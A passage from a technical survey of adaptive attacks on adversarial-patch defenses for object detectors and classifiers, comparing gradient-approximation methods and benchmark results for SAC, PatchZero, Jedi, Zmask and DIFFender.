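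Where the attacker places the substitute may matter more than its shape. A segmenter computes an unbounded score for each pixel and converts it to a probability $s$ with a sigmoid, whose slope is $s(1-s)$. This slope is 0.24 at $s=0.6$ but only 0.001 at $s=0.999$. If the attacker substitutes the identity for the threshold on $s$, the gradient still passes through the segmenter's sigmoid, so pixels that the segmenter is sure about contribute almost nothing.

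Bengio and colleagues compared the two positions when training their networks and got better results when they passed the gradient directly to the raw score, leaving out the sigmoid's slope. They were not attacking a defense, so the finding may not carry over. But hardening teaches a segmenter to give patch pixels high probabilities, where the sigmoid's slope is close to zero, so an attack with the identity in the usual place could get a very weak gradient from the pixels it most needs to uncover.

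### Three attacks on SAC

SAC has several discrete steps, starting with the segmenter's threshold at 0.5. Shape completion then decides whether each candidate square is close enough to the raw mask, includes a pixel in the completed mask if at least one accepted square covers it, and combines the masks for different patch sizes. It also searches over $\gamma$, which loosens the distance limit, until a mask appears. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of getting a gradient through these steps.

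The first attack uses a straight-through estimator at each threshold and treats the $\gamma$ search as fixed. The search runs normally in the forward pass, but the gradient ignores how the patch affects where the search stops.

For a candidate square of 100 by 100 pixels, marking one more pixel inside the square lowers its distance, as a share of its area, by 1/10,000, and marking one more pixel outside raises it by the same amount. An attacker who wants to stop the correct square from being accepted can therefore use this gradient to hide patch pixels from the segmenter or cause false marks elsewhere. This may explain the structured noise that Liu and colleagues saw in patches optimized against the completion step.

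The second attack also used a straight-through estimator for the search. They rewrote the search as a recursion that adds the mask for the next, looser limit only if the current mask is empty, and passed the gradient through the emptiness test. They compared the two attacks on xView for every combination of search settings they had tried when tuning the defense. The second attack was weaker for most combinations and never more than 0.9 mAP points stronger. With the settings they finally chose, the two were nearly equal. Compared with the first attack, the second left the detector's mAP 0.2 points lower with patches of 100 pixels per side, 1.1 points higher with 75-pixel patches, and 0.4 points higher with 50-pixel patches.

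The third attack came from a concern about the second completion threshold, which checks whether at least one accepted square covers a pixel. A straight-through estimator passes the gradient through the count of accepted squares to all 10,000 of the 100-pixel-wide squares that could cover the pixel, including those far from being accepted. Checking whether the maximum is at least 1, instead of the count, gives the same result and sends the gradient only to accepted squares. But computing a maximum over every block would be slower than using cumulative sums.

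Liu and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the maximum that does work with cumulative sums, called log-sum-exp:

$$\frac1C\log\sum_{k}e^{C a_k}$$

Here $a_k$ is 1 if square $k$ is accepted and 0 if not, and $C=10\log 100$, which is about 46. If one square is accepted, its term dominates the sum and the result is almost exactly 1. If no square is accepted, every term equals 1, and the result for 10,000 squares is $\log(10{,}000)/46$, or 0.2.

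This attack was also weaker than the first for nearly all settings. With the chosen settings, it left the mAP 1.1, 2.7 and 1.3 points higher than the first attack did for patches of 100, 75 and 50 pixels, respectively. At one of the other settings, the gap was 8.7 points. Liu and colleagues think the approximation caused this, because the attack optimized the patch against a slightly different defense from the real one.

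This explanation is plausible because Liu and colleagues also used the approximation in the forward pass, which Athalye and colleagues found to be much less effective. A natural fourth attack, which Liu and colleagues do not report trying, would use the real threshold in the forward pass and log-sum-exp only for the gradient. Their first attack was the strongest they found, and they used it for all their published adaptive results.

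### The headline results

They evaluated SAC on 1,000 test images from each dataset, using 200 PGD steps of size 0.01 and one square patch per image at a random location. They repeated each test three times with new locations. For the other defenses, JPEG compression, spatial smoothing (a blurring filter) and local gradient smoothing, they used BPDA, replacing the whole preprocessing step with the identity in the backward pass. The table gives the mAP of Faster R-CNN with patches of 100 by 100 pixels.

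| Defense | COCO, clean | COCO, non-adaptive | COCO, adaptive | xView, clean | xView, non-adaptive | xView, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 27.2 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| JPEG compression | 45.6 | 37.2 | 18.0 | 23.3 | 15.9 | 8.3 |
| Spatial smoothing | 46.0 | 38.1 | 17.5 | 21.8 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 42.7 | 35.2 | 15.9 | 19.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| SAC | 49.0 | 45.0 | 44.0 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 22.1 |

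On COCO, the patch lowers the undefended detector's score by 34.6 points. Against a non-adaptive attack, local gradient smoothing recovers 60% of that loss and JPEG compression recovers 66%. Against an adaptive attack, they recover 4% and 10%. SAC recovers 88% against the non-adaptive attack and 86% against the adaptive one.

The most basic form of BPDA was enough to defeat the three simple defenses, all of which leave most of the image's content in place. On COCO, even the adversarially trained detector, with its mAP of 18.6, did slightly better than any of them under adaptive attack.

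Liu and colleagues examined SAC's remaining failures. In very rare cases it missed the patch. In others it removed the patch correctly, but the patch had covered the object. The black square left in place of the patch could also cause a false detection, more often on COCO, which has classes such as televisions, traffic lights and suitcases that resemble black blocks. In one image the detector reported the square as a TV. An adaptive attacker could try to exploit this by controlling the size and position of the black area without exposing any of the patch.

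### What a one-point drop can mean

On COCO, an attacker with full knowledge of SAC lowered mAP by only one point more than a non-adaptive attacker. The standard deviation over three repetitions was 0.6 points under the non-adaptive attack and 0.3 under the adaptive one, so the difference is barely larger than the noise. The adaptive attack was stronger in all six comparisons across both datasets and all patch sizes, by 0.6 to 2.1 points, which suggests a real but very small advantage.

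One explanation is that the hardened segmenter is hard to fool. The best evidence is the ablation, in which the same kind of attack cut the mAP to 18.7 when the segmenter had no self-adversarial training. The attack can therefore get a useful gradient through the segmenter's threshold, so the training must have changed something when the attack fails against the hardened version.

But the training may have changed the gradients more than the robustness. Athalye and colleagues describe a case of this with thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors used a version of PGD adapted to such codes for adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy on small photographs against the same attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80%, but accuracy dropped to 30% when they used BPDA with a smooth ramp in place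 of each digit. The same adversarial training without the encoding gives about 50%, so the encoding reduced the model's robustness even though it appeared to improve it.

SAC's test has some of the same features. Liu and colleagues tested the segmenter with the same number and size of PGD steps they had used to harden it. The training and test attacks have different objectives, but the segmenter could still learn to resist the patches that this optimizer tends to reach. They also tuned the completion settings against adaptive attacks, which favors settings that block the gradient just as much as it favors settings that cover the patch.

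The 200 steps in the SAC test are also few for a gradient this indirect. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 steps, as many as each attack needed to converge, and argue that it makes no sense to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand. If a quarter of the 200 steps move a pixel the wrong way, it makes half the net progress it otherwise would.

The comparison of the three attacks is another reason for caution, because the measured robustness depended heavily on the attacker's technique. Changing how the gradient passed through one threshold changed the result by up to 8.7 points. Both of Liu and colleagues' refinements weakened the attack, but others might strengthen it, such as passing the gradient directly to the segmenter's raw score or adding a loss term that rewards the patch for escaping the mask.

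PatchZero lost about 6 points to an adaptive attack on PASCAL VOC and 20 on ImageNet with PGD. These drops don't show that SAC is more robust than PatchZero, because the tasks and patches differ and the larger drop could also mean that Xu and colleagues attacked their own defense more effectively.

The evidence for SAC's hardening is stronger than the evidence for its completion step. Completion raised the COCO score under adaptive attack from 40.5 to 44.0, but it also put three more thresholds and a search between the attacker and the segmenter. Some of the 3.5-point gain may come from the attacker having a weaker gradient. One could check this by optimizing patches against the segmenter without completion, then running them through the full defense. If they did more damage than patches optimized against the full defense, the attack on the full defense was too weak. The next section covers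 later, stronger attacks on SAC by other researchers.

### When the fill repaints the patch

A black fill is a constant, so the gradient through it is simple. Inpainting computes new content $F$ from the rest of the image:

$$\hat x=x\odot(1-\hat M)+F\big(x\odot(1-\hat M),\hat M\big)\odot\hat M$$

If the mask covers the whole patch, $F$ receives no patch pixels at all. The attacker then has no control over the repainted content, however powerful or fragile the inpainting network is, and the attack still has to go through the mask. The simplest approach is to run the inpainting forward and treat its output as a constant when computing the gradient. In the one-pixel example, if the inpainting would put 0.5 in place of the pixel, the straight-through estimate becomes

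$$(0.5-0.8)\times1\times0.5=-0.15$$

The gradient has the same sign as with a black fill but is weaker, because uncovering the pixel changes the downstream model's input less. A patch pixel whose color matches the repainted content gives no gradient signal, since the downstream model receives the same value whether or not the pixel is covered.

When the mask misses part of the patch, inpainting spreads the exposed pixels' color into the masked area, whereas a black fill leaves that area unaffected. Suppose the algorithm sets a masked pixel to the average of four visible neighbors, three background pixels at 0.4 and one exposed patch pixel. The attacker can give the exposed pixel any value from 0 to 1, and so can set the masked pixel anywhere from 0.3 to 0.55. Jedi's inpainting works inward from the edge in a similar way, so pixels farther in depend partly on the repainted one. The exposed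 border strips that caused trouble for PatchZero could therefore do more harm with inpainting than with a flat color.

For a fixed mask, an average like this one is differentiable, so the attacker can compute exactly how each exposed pixel affects the fill. A change in the mask is harder to handle because it changes which pixels the algorithm copies from and in what order. Athalye and colleagues broke two related defenses, one that randomly drops pixels and restores them, and one that rebuilds the image from small pieces of clean images. Both are random and non-differentiable, so the attack combined BPDA with EOT, and it reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. However, these defenses keep the output close to the input and mask no region, so the attack didn't have to deal with a localizer.

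A network that repaints the image is differentiable in principle, but many generative models run in a long series of steps, and the gradient can vanish or explode as it passes back through them. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move an image toward more probable pixel values, had this problem. The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack on the whole pipeline as impractical and reported 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid computing the gradient through every step and reduced accuracy to 9%.

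They were less successful against Defense-GAN, which replaces the input with the nearest image that a generative network can produce. Their BPDA attack succeeded on only 45% of handwritten digits. But they showed that the generator can produce images that fool the classifier, and a perfect version of the defense would leave those images unchanged. The attack fell short only because the real defense searches for the nearest image imperfectly. An attack on a generative fill may fail for a similar reason, and the problem is greater for diffusion models, which a later section covers.

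An attacker can also work without gradients. *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense* (2021), which reconstructs the whole image before classifying it, reports tests with BPDA and with an attack that uses only the model's final decisions. The decision-only attack needs no substitute function, so it offers some check on the BPDA result.

*Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) uses BPDA to test a full pipeline that finds the patch and repaints it before a ResNet-50 classifies the image. With patches on 5% of the image, accuracy was 89.38% when the attack combined BPDA with the method of Brown and colleagues and 88.00% when it combined BPDA with LaVAN. In the same test, accuracy with local gradient smoothing was 77.37% and 68.50%, respectively.

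The results for local gradient smoothing are a reason to doubt the test. The defense still got more than two-thirds of its answers right, but Chiang and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy to 3% with slightly smaller patches. They attacked a different classifier and counted any wrong label as a success, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the test probably missed many patches that would have beaten local gradient smoothing, and it may have missed them for the inpainting defense too.

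## Patches optimized to escape the localizer

An attacker who backpropagates through the whole pipeline needs a differentiable substitute for every threshold in it. Another kind of adaptive attack avoids most of this work by optimizing the patch on a weighted sum of two objectives, harming the downstream model and keeping the localizer's scores low.

### Two aims in one loss

Suppose the localizer is a segmenter that gives pixel $p$ the patch probability $s_p$. The attacker looks for the patch that solves

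$$\max_P\ \mathcal L\big(h(A(x,l,P));\,y\big)-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{p\in\Omega}s_p$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of patch pixels and $|\Omega|$ is their number. The first term is the ordinary attack on the detector, computed on the image before any masking. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is the average patch probability the localizer assigns to the pixels in $\Omega$. Neither term contains a threshold, so plain PGD works. Against a localizer that outputs boxes, the attacker replaces $s_p$ with the confidence of the boxes around the patch. For a universal patch, the attacker averages the whole expression over many images.

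With $\lambda=0$ the attack is non-adaptive, and a localizer trained on such patches finds most of them. With a very large $\lambda$ the attacker gets something like a plain white square, which the localizer ignores but which does no harm. The attacker needs an intermediate $\lambda$ to make a patch that does harm and escapes the localizer.

The single pixel from the previous section shows how sensitive the result can be to $\lambda$. Its patch probability is $s=0.2+0.5x$, so the mask covers it whenever its value $x$ is above 0.6. The attacker wants a bright output, which without a mask is $x$, and so maximizes $x-\lambda s$, which has a slope of $1-0.5\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is below 2, PGD brightens the pixel to 1.0 and the mask blacks it out. If $\lambda$ is above 2, PGD darkens the pixel to 0, where it is visible but black.

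The attacker can fix this by penalizing only the part of the probability above the threshold, $\max(0,\,s-0.5)$. The penalty is then zero once the probability falls to 0.5, and PGD goes back to brightening the pixel.

| Penalty | Weight | Final pixel value | Patch probability | Output after the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole probability | 1 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Whole probability | 3 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0 |
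| Only the part above 0.5 | 3 | about 0.6 | about 0.50 | 0.6 |

In a real image the probabilities don't change linearly, so the attacker has to tune the weight, for example by raising it while the mask still covers the patch and lowering it once the patch escapes.

The formula for the whole-pipeline gradient suggests why the combined loss can also be the stronger attack. Once the mask covers the patch, the straight-through signal for uncovering a pixel $q$ carries the factor $g_qx_q$, where $g_q$ is the detector's gradient at that pixel. The update lowers the patch probability at $q$ if $g_q$ is positive, but raises it and hides the pixel more firmly if $g_q$ is negative. Because $g_q$ is computed with the patch blacked out, its sign is a poor guide to how the patch's own colors would affect the detector. In contrast, the penalty in the combined loss pushes every patch pixel toward escape,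 and the first term measures the harm of the visible patch.

The combined loss overstates the harm when the mask still covers part of the patch, because its first term is accurate only if the patch escapes. A careful attacker therefore runs the real defense on each candidate patch and keeps the one that does the most damage with the defense in place.

In 2019, Saha and colleagues used a loss of this kind against their network for detecting patched images. The network's accuracy collapsed, while YOLOv2's mAP under attack rose by only 1.4 points, so evading the network barely weakened the patch's effect on YOLOv2.

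### Part of a patch is enough

The attacker only has to keep a pixel's patch probability below the localizer's threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a probability of 0.49 keeps the pixel out of the mask as well as 0.01 does, so the attacker can optimize the patch to harm the detector within that limit.

The attack can also succeed when some patch pixels stay above the threshold and are masked. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels fills 4% of an image of 500 by 500. If the mask misses half of the patch, the visible half covers 2% of the image, the same share that LaVAN needed to fool Inception v3. A hiding attack needs even less, since a detector drops a person once its confidence falls below the cutoff.

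Shape completion makes partial escape harder, because when the segmenter marks most of the patch, completion can cover the rest. But the attacker can choose which part to leave detectable. If $\Omega$ leaves out one block of 25 by 25 pixels, the penalty applies only to the other 9,375 pixels, and the segmenter may mark only that block. By the hand calculation in the section on completion, SAC would then accept a small square around the block and leave about 93% of the patch in the image.

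### A joint attack on SAC and PatchZero

Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, treated patch removal as finding pixels that don't fit the distribution of natural images. They later rewrote the paper with two more coauthors as *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing*, which re-attacks published defenses.

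Feng and colleagues split every defense that finds and removes patches into two parts. An out-of-distribution oracle flags pixels that look unlike natural image data, and a smoother replaces them. In SAC, the oracle is the segmenter with shape completion and the smoother is the black fill. If the oracle doesn't flag a patch, the patch reaches the downstream model unchanged. Feng and colleagues therefore attack the oracle and the downstream model at the same time, and report that this works better than attacking the pipeline end to end.

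With patches of 100 by 100 pixels, the attack cut SAC's mAP on COCO from 53.6 to 6.2. PatchZero's mAP on PASCAL VOC fell from 68.9 to 7.0.

These results are far below those the defenses' inventors published. Liu and colleagues reported 44.0 for SAC under their own adaptive attack, with the same patch size and dataset. Xu and colleagues reported 60.0 for PatchZero on VOC, with a slightly larger patch but an attacker limited to 30% of the pixel range. SAC's 6.2 is even below the 14.4 that Liu and colleagues measured for the undefended detector under attack.

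The test conditions differed between the papers. SAC starts at 53.6 in one and scores 49.0 on clean COCO images in the other, so a gap of a few points is not meaningful. But a gap of 38 points is too large to attribute to test conditions, and it suggests that most of SAC's apparent resistance to adaptive attack came from the attack's failure to find patches that would have worked.

Feng and colleagues were proposing their own defense, so they had a reason to want the older ones to fail. But a successful attack is better evidence than a failed one, because a patch that gets past the segmenter shows that the defense can be beaten on that image, while a failed attack may only mean that the optimizer was too weak.

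### Rules for what a patch may look like

The 2022 version describes an ideal preprocessor, which turns an input into a plausible natural image while changing it as little as possible. A patch could survive this preprocessor only if it were plausible itself. Nobody can write down the full distribution of natural images, so Feng and colleagues approximated it with three hand-written rules.

The first rule measures fine detail by summing the high-frequency content in 8-by-8-pixel windows, ignoring windows where a depth map shows the edge of an object. It then blacks out any roughly rectangular region of at least 3,000 pixels that has enough fine detail. The second rule blacks out a pixel if the 9-by-9 window around it contains at least 11 of 16 hues and is strongly saturated. The third divides all colors into 4,096 bins, keeps the 1,362 bins that occur often enough in the training images, and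 changes every other color to the nearest color in those bins.

They tested the rules on 165 images from CARLA, a driving simulator, with a Faster R-CNN detector, and built two adaptive attacks by hand. In both, a solid-color cross with bars eight pixels wide divides the patch into quarters. One attack makes the cross white and, when a color rule is active, the rest of the patch gray. The other lets the optimizer choose the color of the cross and, after each step, clamps the patch to the colors the active rules allow. The table gives the detector's mAP, which without the rules was 44.67 on clean images and 19.33 under attack.

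| Active rules | Non-adaptive attack | White cross | Free-color cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail | 33.67 | 31.33 | 18.33 |
| Fine detail and hue | 44.33 | 36.67 | 44.67 |
| All three | 44.33 | 38.00 | 43.33 |

With only the fine-detail rule active, the free-color cross brought the detector below its undefended score. The cross probably worked by breaking up the single large region that the rule looks for, and the attacker could still fill the quarters of the patch with fine detail.

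With all three rules active, the worst attack left the detector at 38.00 mAP, so the rules recovered about three-quarters of the lost mAP. This estimate is too generous, because the free-color attack was poorly optimized. It could have chosen the same gray patch with the same white cross, since a gray patch has zero saturation and almost certainly uses only valid colors. A good optimizer would have done at least as much damage as the white-cross attack, but the free-color attack did much less.

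Feng and colleagues acknowledge the weakness. Their attack ran 100 steps and clamped the patch after each one, and they suggest that adding the rules as extra loss terms might work better. This is the combined loss, and the joint attack in the later version follows the same idea.

### The benchmark's adaptive attacks

According to *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (2024), which introduced NutNet, an added defense model may itself be vulnerable to adversarial examples. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues provides some evidence on which localizers are most vulnerable.

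Zheng and colleagues repeated the original papers' attacks on SAC, Jedi, Zmask, DIFFender and NutNet, whose papers discuss adaptive attacks, and designed new attacks for the other defenses. Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard are ordinary detectors that pass gradients all the way through, so the attacker adds their output to the loss, as in the formula above. Local gradient smoothing looks for abrupt changes between neighboring pixels, so the attacker adds a loss term that makes the patch smooth.

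SAC was easy to bypass. Of the four defenses that segment or detect patches, only PAD was largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to gradients that are hard to optimize through, which the next section examines. It is not surprising that Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard failed, because neither had been trained on patches that attack the "patch" class. Ad-YOLO's failure is also consistent with the earlier doubt about its own adaptive result, which was suspiciously good. NAPGuard had the most accurate masks in the benchmark, so accuracy on ordinary patches does not protect against an attacker who optimizes against the localizer.

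The benchmark tests a modified Ad-YOLO. Zheng and colleagues turned its patch boxes into a mask and filled the masked area as they did for the other defenses. This gave every detector in the benchmark the same protection, but it also made a missed patch more harmful, because the published Ad-YOLO can still detect the person around a patch it misses.

Local gradient smoothing was also easier to bypass than the other defenses that rely on fixed properties of patches because, as Zheng and colleagues explain, only some patches contain abrupt pixel changes. *DetectorGuard* (2021), which presents a certified defense, had already listed both local gradient smoothing and digital watermarking as vulnerable to an attacker who knows the defense. Even ordinary attacks now produce fairly smooth patches, because many include a smoothness term so that the patch prints well. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues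 replaced the method's original darkening step with the fills used for the other defenses.

Repeating the original attacks is fair in one sense, because a defense's inventors know it best. But each defense had to withstand its inventors' attacks to be published, so withstanding them again adds little evidence. SAC's failure is more informative, because it failed against the same kind of attack that had lowered its mAP by only one point in the original paper.

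### Why SAC scored 44.0 and then failed

The original test and the benchmark set the attack up in very different ways.

| | Liu and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patch made for | one image and one location | many images |
| Number and place | one per image, at a random location | one on every labeled person |
| Shape and size | square, 50 to 125 pixels per side | mostly rectangular, scaled to fit the person |
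| Attacker's goal | raise the detector's whole training loss | make the detector miss people |
| Detector | Faster R-CNN | 11 detectors |
| Score | mAP over all classes | AP for "person" |
| Result under adaptive attack | 44.0, against 49.0 on clean images | easily bypassed |

Liu and colleagues call their image-specific attack strictly stronger than a universal one. That is true of the best possible patch of each kind, but not necessarily of the patches found with 200 steps of PGD. The comparison also doesn't cover attacks that use several patches or put patches on the objects themselves.

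One established cause is that SAC's segmenter is worse at finding the benchmark's patches, even when the attacker ignores the defense. In SAC's original non-adaptive test, it recovered 88% of the lost mAP. In the benchmark, it recovered only about 22% to 31% of the AP lost to three kinds of noisy patch. Much of this shortfall is because the patches were unfamiliar to SAC. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own dataset, its AP against T-SEA patches rose from 51.82 to 71.61.

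The choice of detector and the number of patches matter much less. In a separate test with T-SEA patches, Zheng and colleagues varied the number of patches per image. With one patch, Faster R-CNN's AP was 43.67 without a defense and 67.35 with SAC. SAC still recovered only about 44% of the lost AP, even though the detector and patch count matched the original setup. With three patches, AP was 36.52 without a defense and 61.39 with SAC, so SAC's advantage stayed at about 24 points. The hand calculation showed that two equal patches can leave SAC's shape completion with nothing to return, but this doesn't seem to have hurt SAC much here.

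Putting the patch on the person doesn't explain the shortfall either. The patch hides part of the person, but NAPGuard reached 85.92 and NutNet 86.12 in the same single-patch test. A better mask could therefore have recovered at least 18 of the points that SAC failed to recover.

The discussion so far concerns non-adaptive patches. The adaptive attack worked in the benchmark but not in the original paper, and there are at least three plausible reasons, which the benchmark doesn't test separately. Averaging over many images may give the attacker a steadier gradient than a single image does, which helps when each gradient is only an estimate. A strip of exposed patch may also do more harm on a person's chest than in a random corner, where it has to act at a distance. Finally, many people in the 416-by-416-pixel images are small, so SAC's segmenter may miss their patches, which are much smaller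 than the 100-pixel squares it trained on.

None of the three applies fully to the joint attack by Feng and colleagues, who kept the COCO dataset, the 100-by-100-pixel patch and the mAP score. The most obvious change was how the attacker used the segmenter's output. SAC thus failed against its inventors' attack method when the kind of patch changed, and against a different method with a similar patch. The 44.0 seems to describe SAC's performance against one combination of attack and patch, not its overall robustness.

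### Does hiding from Jedi or Zmask weaken the patch?

Zheng and colleagues found Jedi and Zmask relatively robust to adaptive attacks. Jedi detects high entropy in the image, and Zmask detects unusually strong activations inside the network, measured in standard deviations above normal. They argue that all effective patches have both properties, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the attack, and no weight in the combined loss gives a patch that is both hidden and harmful.

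If this were strictly true, it would be the best protection a localizer could have, since it wouldn't depend on blocking gradients or on training data. Some evidence supports it. In Jedi's experiments, the entropy of a patch rose above the natural average during optimization, even when the patch started as a uniform image. Restricting a patch's appearance also clearly weakens the attack. In the benchmark, the undefended detectors kept an AP of 71 to 73 under two kinds of naturalistic patch but only 34 to 44 under three noisy ones.

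But the naturalistic patches don't show that entropy or fine detail determines whether a defense catches a patch. Zheng and colleagues compared the two groups and found little difference in their high-frequency content. They think defenses miss naturalistic patches because the patches' overall distribution differs from that of the training patches. The attacker may also have had fewer patches to choose from, because an image generator can produce only some patterns.

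The rise in entropy shows that unconstrained optimization leads to high-entropy patches, but it also doesn't show that every harmful patch has high entropy. Local gradient smoothing relied on a similar assumption, that harmful patches contain abrupt pixel changes, and attackers got around it with smooth patches that still worked.

That failure doesn't carry over directly, because smoothness and entropy are different properties. In a window of 16 by 16 pixels, a black-and-white checkerboard has an entropy of 1 bit, although its neighboring pixels differ as much as possible. A ramp that uses each of 256 gray levels once has the maximum entropy of 8 bits, although neighbors differ by at most 16 levels. Jedi would flag only the ramp, and local gradient smoothing would flag only the checkerboard. An attacker could therefore try to evade Jedi with a patch that has sharp edges and very few colors,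 keeping the contrast but lowering the entropy. Such a patch would test the argument directly, but how much harm it could do is an open question.

The attacker also only has to bring the patch's entropy below Jedi's threshold, which lies above the clean average and rises in images with busy scenery. Patches had only about 30% more entropy than natural crops, so removing part of that excess may be enough. This happened on INRIA even without an adaptive attacker. Jedi missed most of the naturalistic patches there, although they were very harmful.

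The argument is more convincing for Zmask. A patch can change distant predictions only through the network's activations, so weaker activations should mean less influence. But a patch on a person doesn't need to affect distant predictions, and it could also hide the person by lowering the activations that respond to people. The benchmark's results suggest that strong patches can get past Zmask without being optimized to evade it. Against the most damaging of these patches, the DDETR detector's AP with Zmask was 6.43, and CenterNet's was 18.79.

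These low scores also weaken the finding that the two defenses are relatively robust. Averaged over all non-adaptive hiding attacks, both protected the detectors slightly less well than SAC. An adaptive attacker has less to gain against a defense that already lets many ordinary patches through, so a small further drop under adaptive attack is weak evidence that the trade-off exists.

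## Localizers built on diffusion and other generative or pretrained models

SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard learned what patches look like from examples, and attackers can evade them with patches unlike those examples. Other defenses use a model of ordinary images and treat whatever doesn't fit it as a patch, so they need few or no example patches. Several are also hard to attack with gradients, so when an attack on one fails, the defense may be robust or the attack may just be weak.

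### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

A diffusion model is an image generator that works by removing noise. In training, it receives clean images mixed with random noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $a$ runs from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise). A neural network learns to estimate $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. The model makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the estimated noise in many small steps. It can also rework an existing picture by adding a limited amount of noise and then removing it. The result keeps the broad layout, but the model fills in the details, so they tend to resemble its training images.

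The model can also estimate the clean image in a single step by solving the formula for $x_0$:

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-a}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt a}$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise. This is fast but rough. Suppose $a=0.25$, a pixel has the value 0.8 and the noise is 1.0, which gives a mixture of 1.266. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the formula returns 0.973, so an error of 0.1 in the noise becomes an error of 0.17 in the pixel.

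Stable Diffusion, the model DIFFender uses, also takes a text prompt that steers its estimates. To reduce computation, it denoises a compressed version of the image in which each cell represents 8 by 8 pixels.

### Finding a patch from two denoised images

Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFender*, first tried to clean patched images with DiffPure, an existing method that adds noise to the whole image and then removes it. DiffPure works well against changes too small to see, but not against patches. With little noise the patch remained, and with a lot of noise the rest of the picture changed too. Under two patch attacks, the Inception-v3 classifier with DiffPure was right on only 10.5% and 15.2% of images.

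At a noise ratio of about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, denoising restored most of the picture but not the patch. Different denoised versions of the same image differed mainly inside the patch. Kang and colleagues suggest this happens because the model has learned what real images look like, and a patch is either far more complex than real images or out of place in the scene.

DIFFender uses this disagreement to find the patch. It adds noise at a ratio of 0.5 and makes two one-step estimates of the clean image, $x_a$ with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and $x_b$ with an empty prompt. It repeats this three times, averages the differences and applies a threshold:

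$$\hat M=\mathrm{Binarize}\Big(\frac1m\sum_i\big(x_a^i-x_b^i\big)\Big)$$

DIFFender then smooths the mask and widens it slightly. Stable Diffusion repaints the masked area with a second prompt, such as "clean", this time running all the denoising steps.

Kang and colleagues tune both prompts by using gradient descent to optimize 16 vectors that represent each prompt. The loss adds up the error in the mask, the pixel difference between the repaired and clean images, and the difference between the features a network computes from each image. They tune on eight attacked images, all made with the method of Brown and colleagues. As printed, the mask error counts only patch pixels, so only the two repair terms discourage marking the background as part of the patch.

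The tuned prompts helped most against the attack they were tuned on. Inception-v3's accuracy under that attack was 76.4% with empty prompts, 77.9% with the words "adversarial" and "clean" as prompts, and 88.3% with tuned vectors. Under three other attacks, tuning added between 3.9 and 6.5 points over empty prompts. Empty prompts probably still work because the two estimates start from different random noise and so differ inside the patch.

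### DIFFender's own adaptive attack

The tests used 512 ImageNet images that the undefended classifier labels correctly, with patches covering 5% of the image. For the adaptive attack, Kang and colleagues ran 100 iterations, approximated the gradient with BPDA, passed it straight through the thresholds and used EOT to account for the randomness. They combined this with the method of Brown and colleagues and with LaVAN. Two other attacks, GDPA and RHDE, were not adapted to the defense. GDPA optimizes both the position and the content of a patch, and RHDE searches for the best place to put a realistic sticker. The table gives Inception-v3's accuracy in percent.

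| Defense | Clean | Brown and colleagues, adaptive | LaVAN, adaptive | GDPA | RHDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 | 64.8 | 39.8 |
| Local gradient smoothing | 87.9 | 55.5 | 50.4 | 67.2 | 49.6 |
| Jedi | 92.2 | 67.6 | 20.3 | 74.6 | 47.7 |
| SAC | 92.8 | 84.2 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 41.0 |
| DIFFender | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

DIFFender had the highest accuracy under every attack, but the sticker attack, which was not adapted to the defense, reduced its accuracy more than either adaptive attack. An attacker who knows the defense could also use stickers, so its accuracy against an informed attacker is probably no higher than 53.5%.

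The results for Swin-S, a transformer-based classifier, are also hard to take at face value. With DIFFender, it classified 93.8% of clean images correctly and 94.5% of images under the adaptive version of Brown and colleagues' attack. The difference is about four images out of 512 and could be chance, but the attack did not lower accuracy. Local gradient smoothing also kept 55.5% accuracy on Inception-v3 under the same kind of attack, although Chiang and colleagues had already broken it.

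*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extended the work and varied the patch size. DIFFender's accuracy was 86.1% with patches covering 0.5% of the image, 88.3% at 5% and 56.6% at 15%. An attacker who tailors the patch to each image can reproduce a smaller patch inside a larger one by leaving the extra pixels unchanged, so true robustness can't rise with patch size at a given location. If these patches were image-specific, the attack at 5% missed some patches that would have worked.

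The extension also shows how much the defense depends on the diffusion model's training data. Wei and colleagues applied the original DIFFender to infrared pictures of pedestrians, which are rare in that data. Even on pictures without a patch, the detector YOLOv3 missed 42.2% of the pedestrians with the defense and none without it. They added two loss terms for tuning and an "infrared" token learned from ten images, which reduced the share missed to 7.0%. This version cut the success rate of an infrared patch attack from 84.4% to 14.8%.

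### DIFFender in the benchmark

DIFFender did much worse in the 2025 benchmark, where it raised the average AP for person detection under attack from 30.74 to 56.23 and took about 12 seconds per image. Its masks overlapped little with the patches, with a pooled IoU between 7.7 and 13.8 for the five attacks that Zheng and colleagues examined in detail. On YOLOv7, the detector that resisted patches best without a defense, DIFFender lowered the average AP under attack from 65.14 to 56.53.

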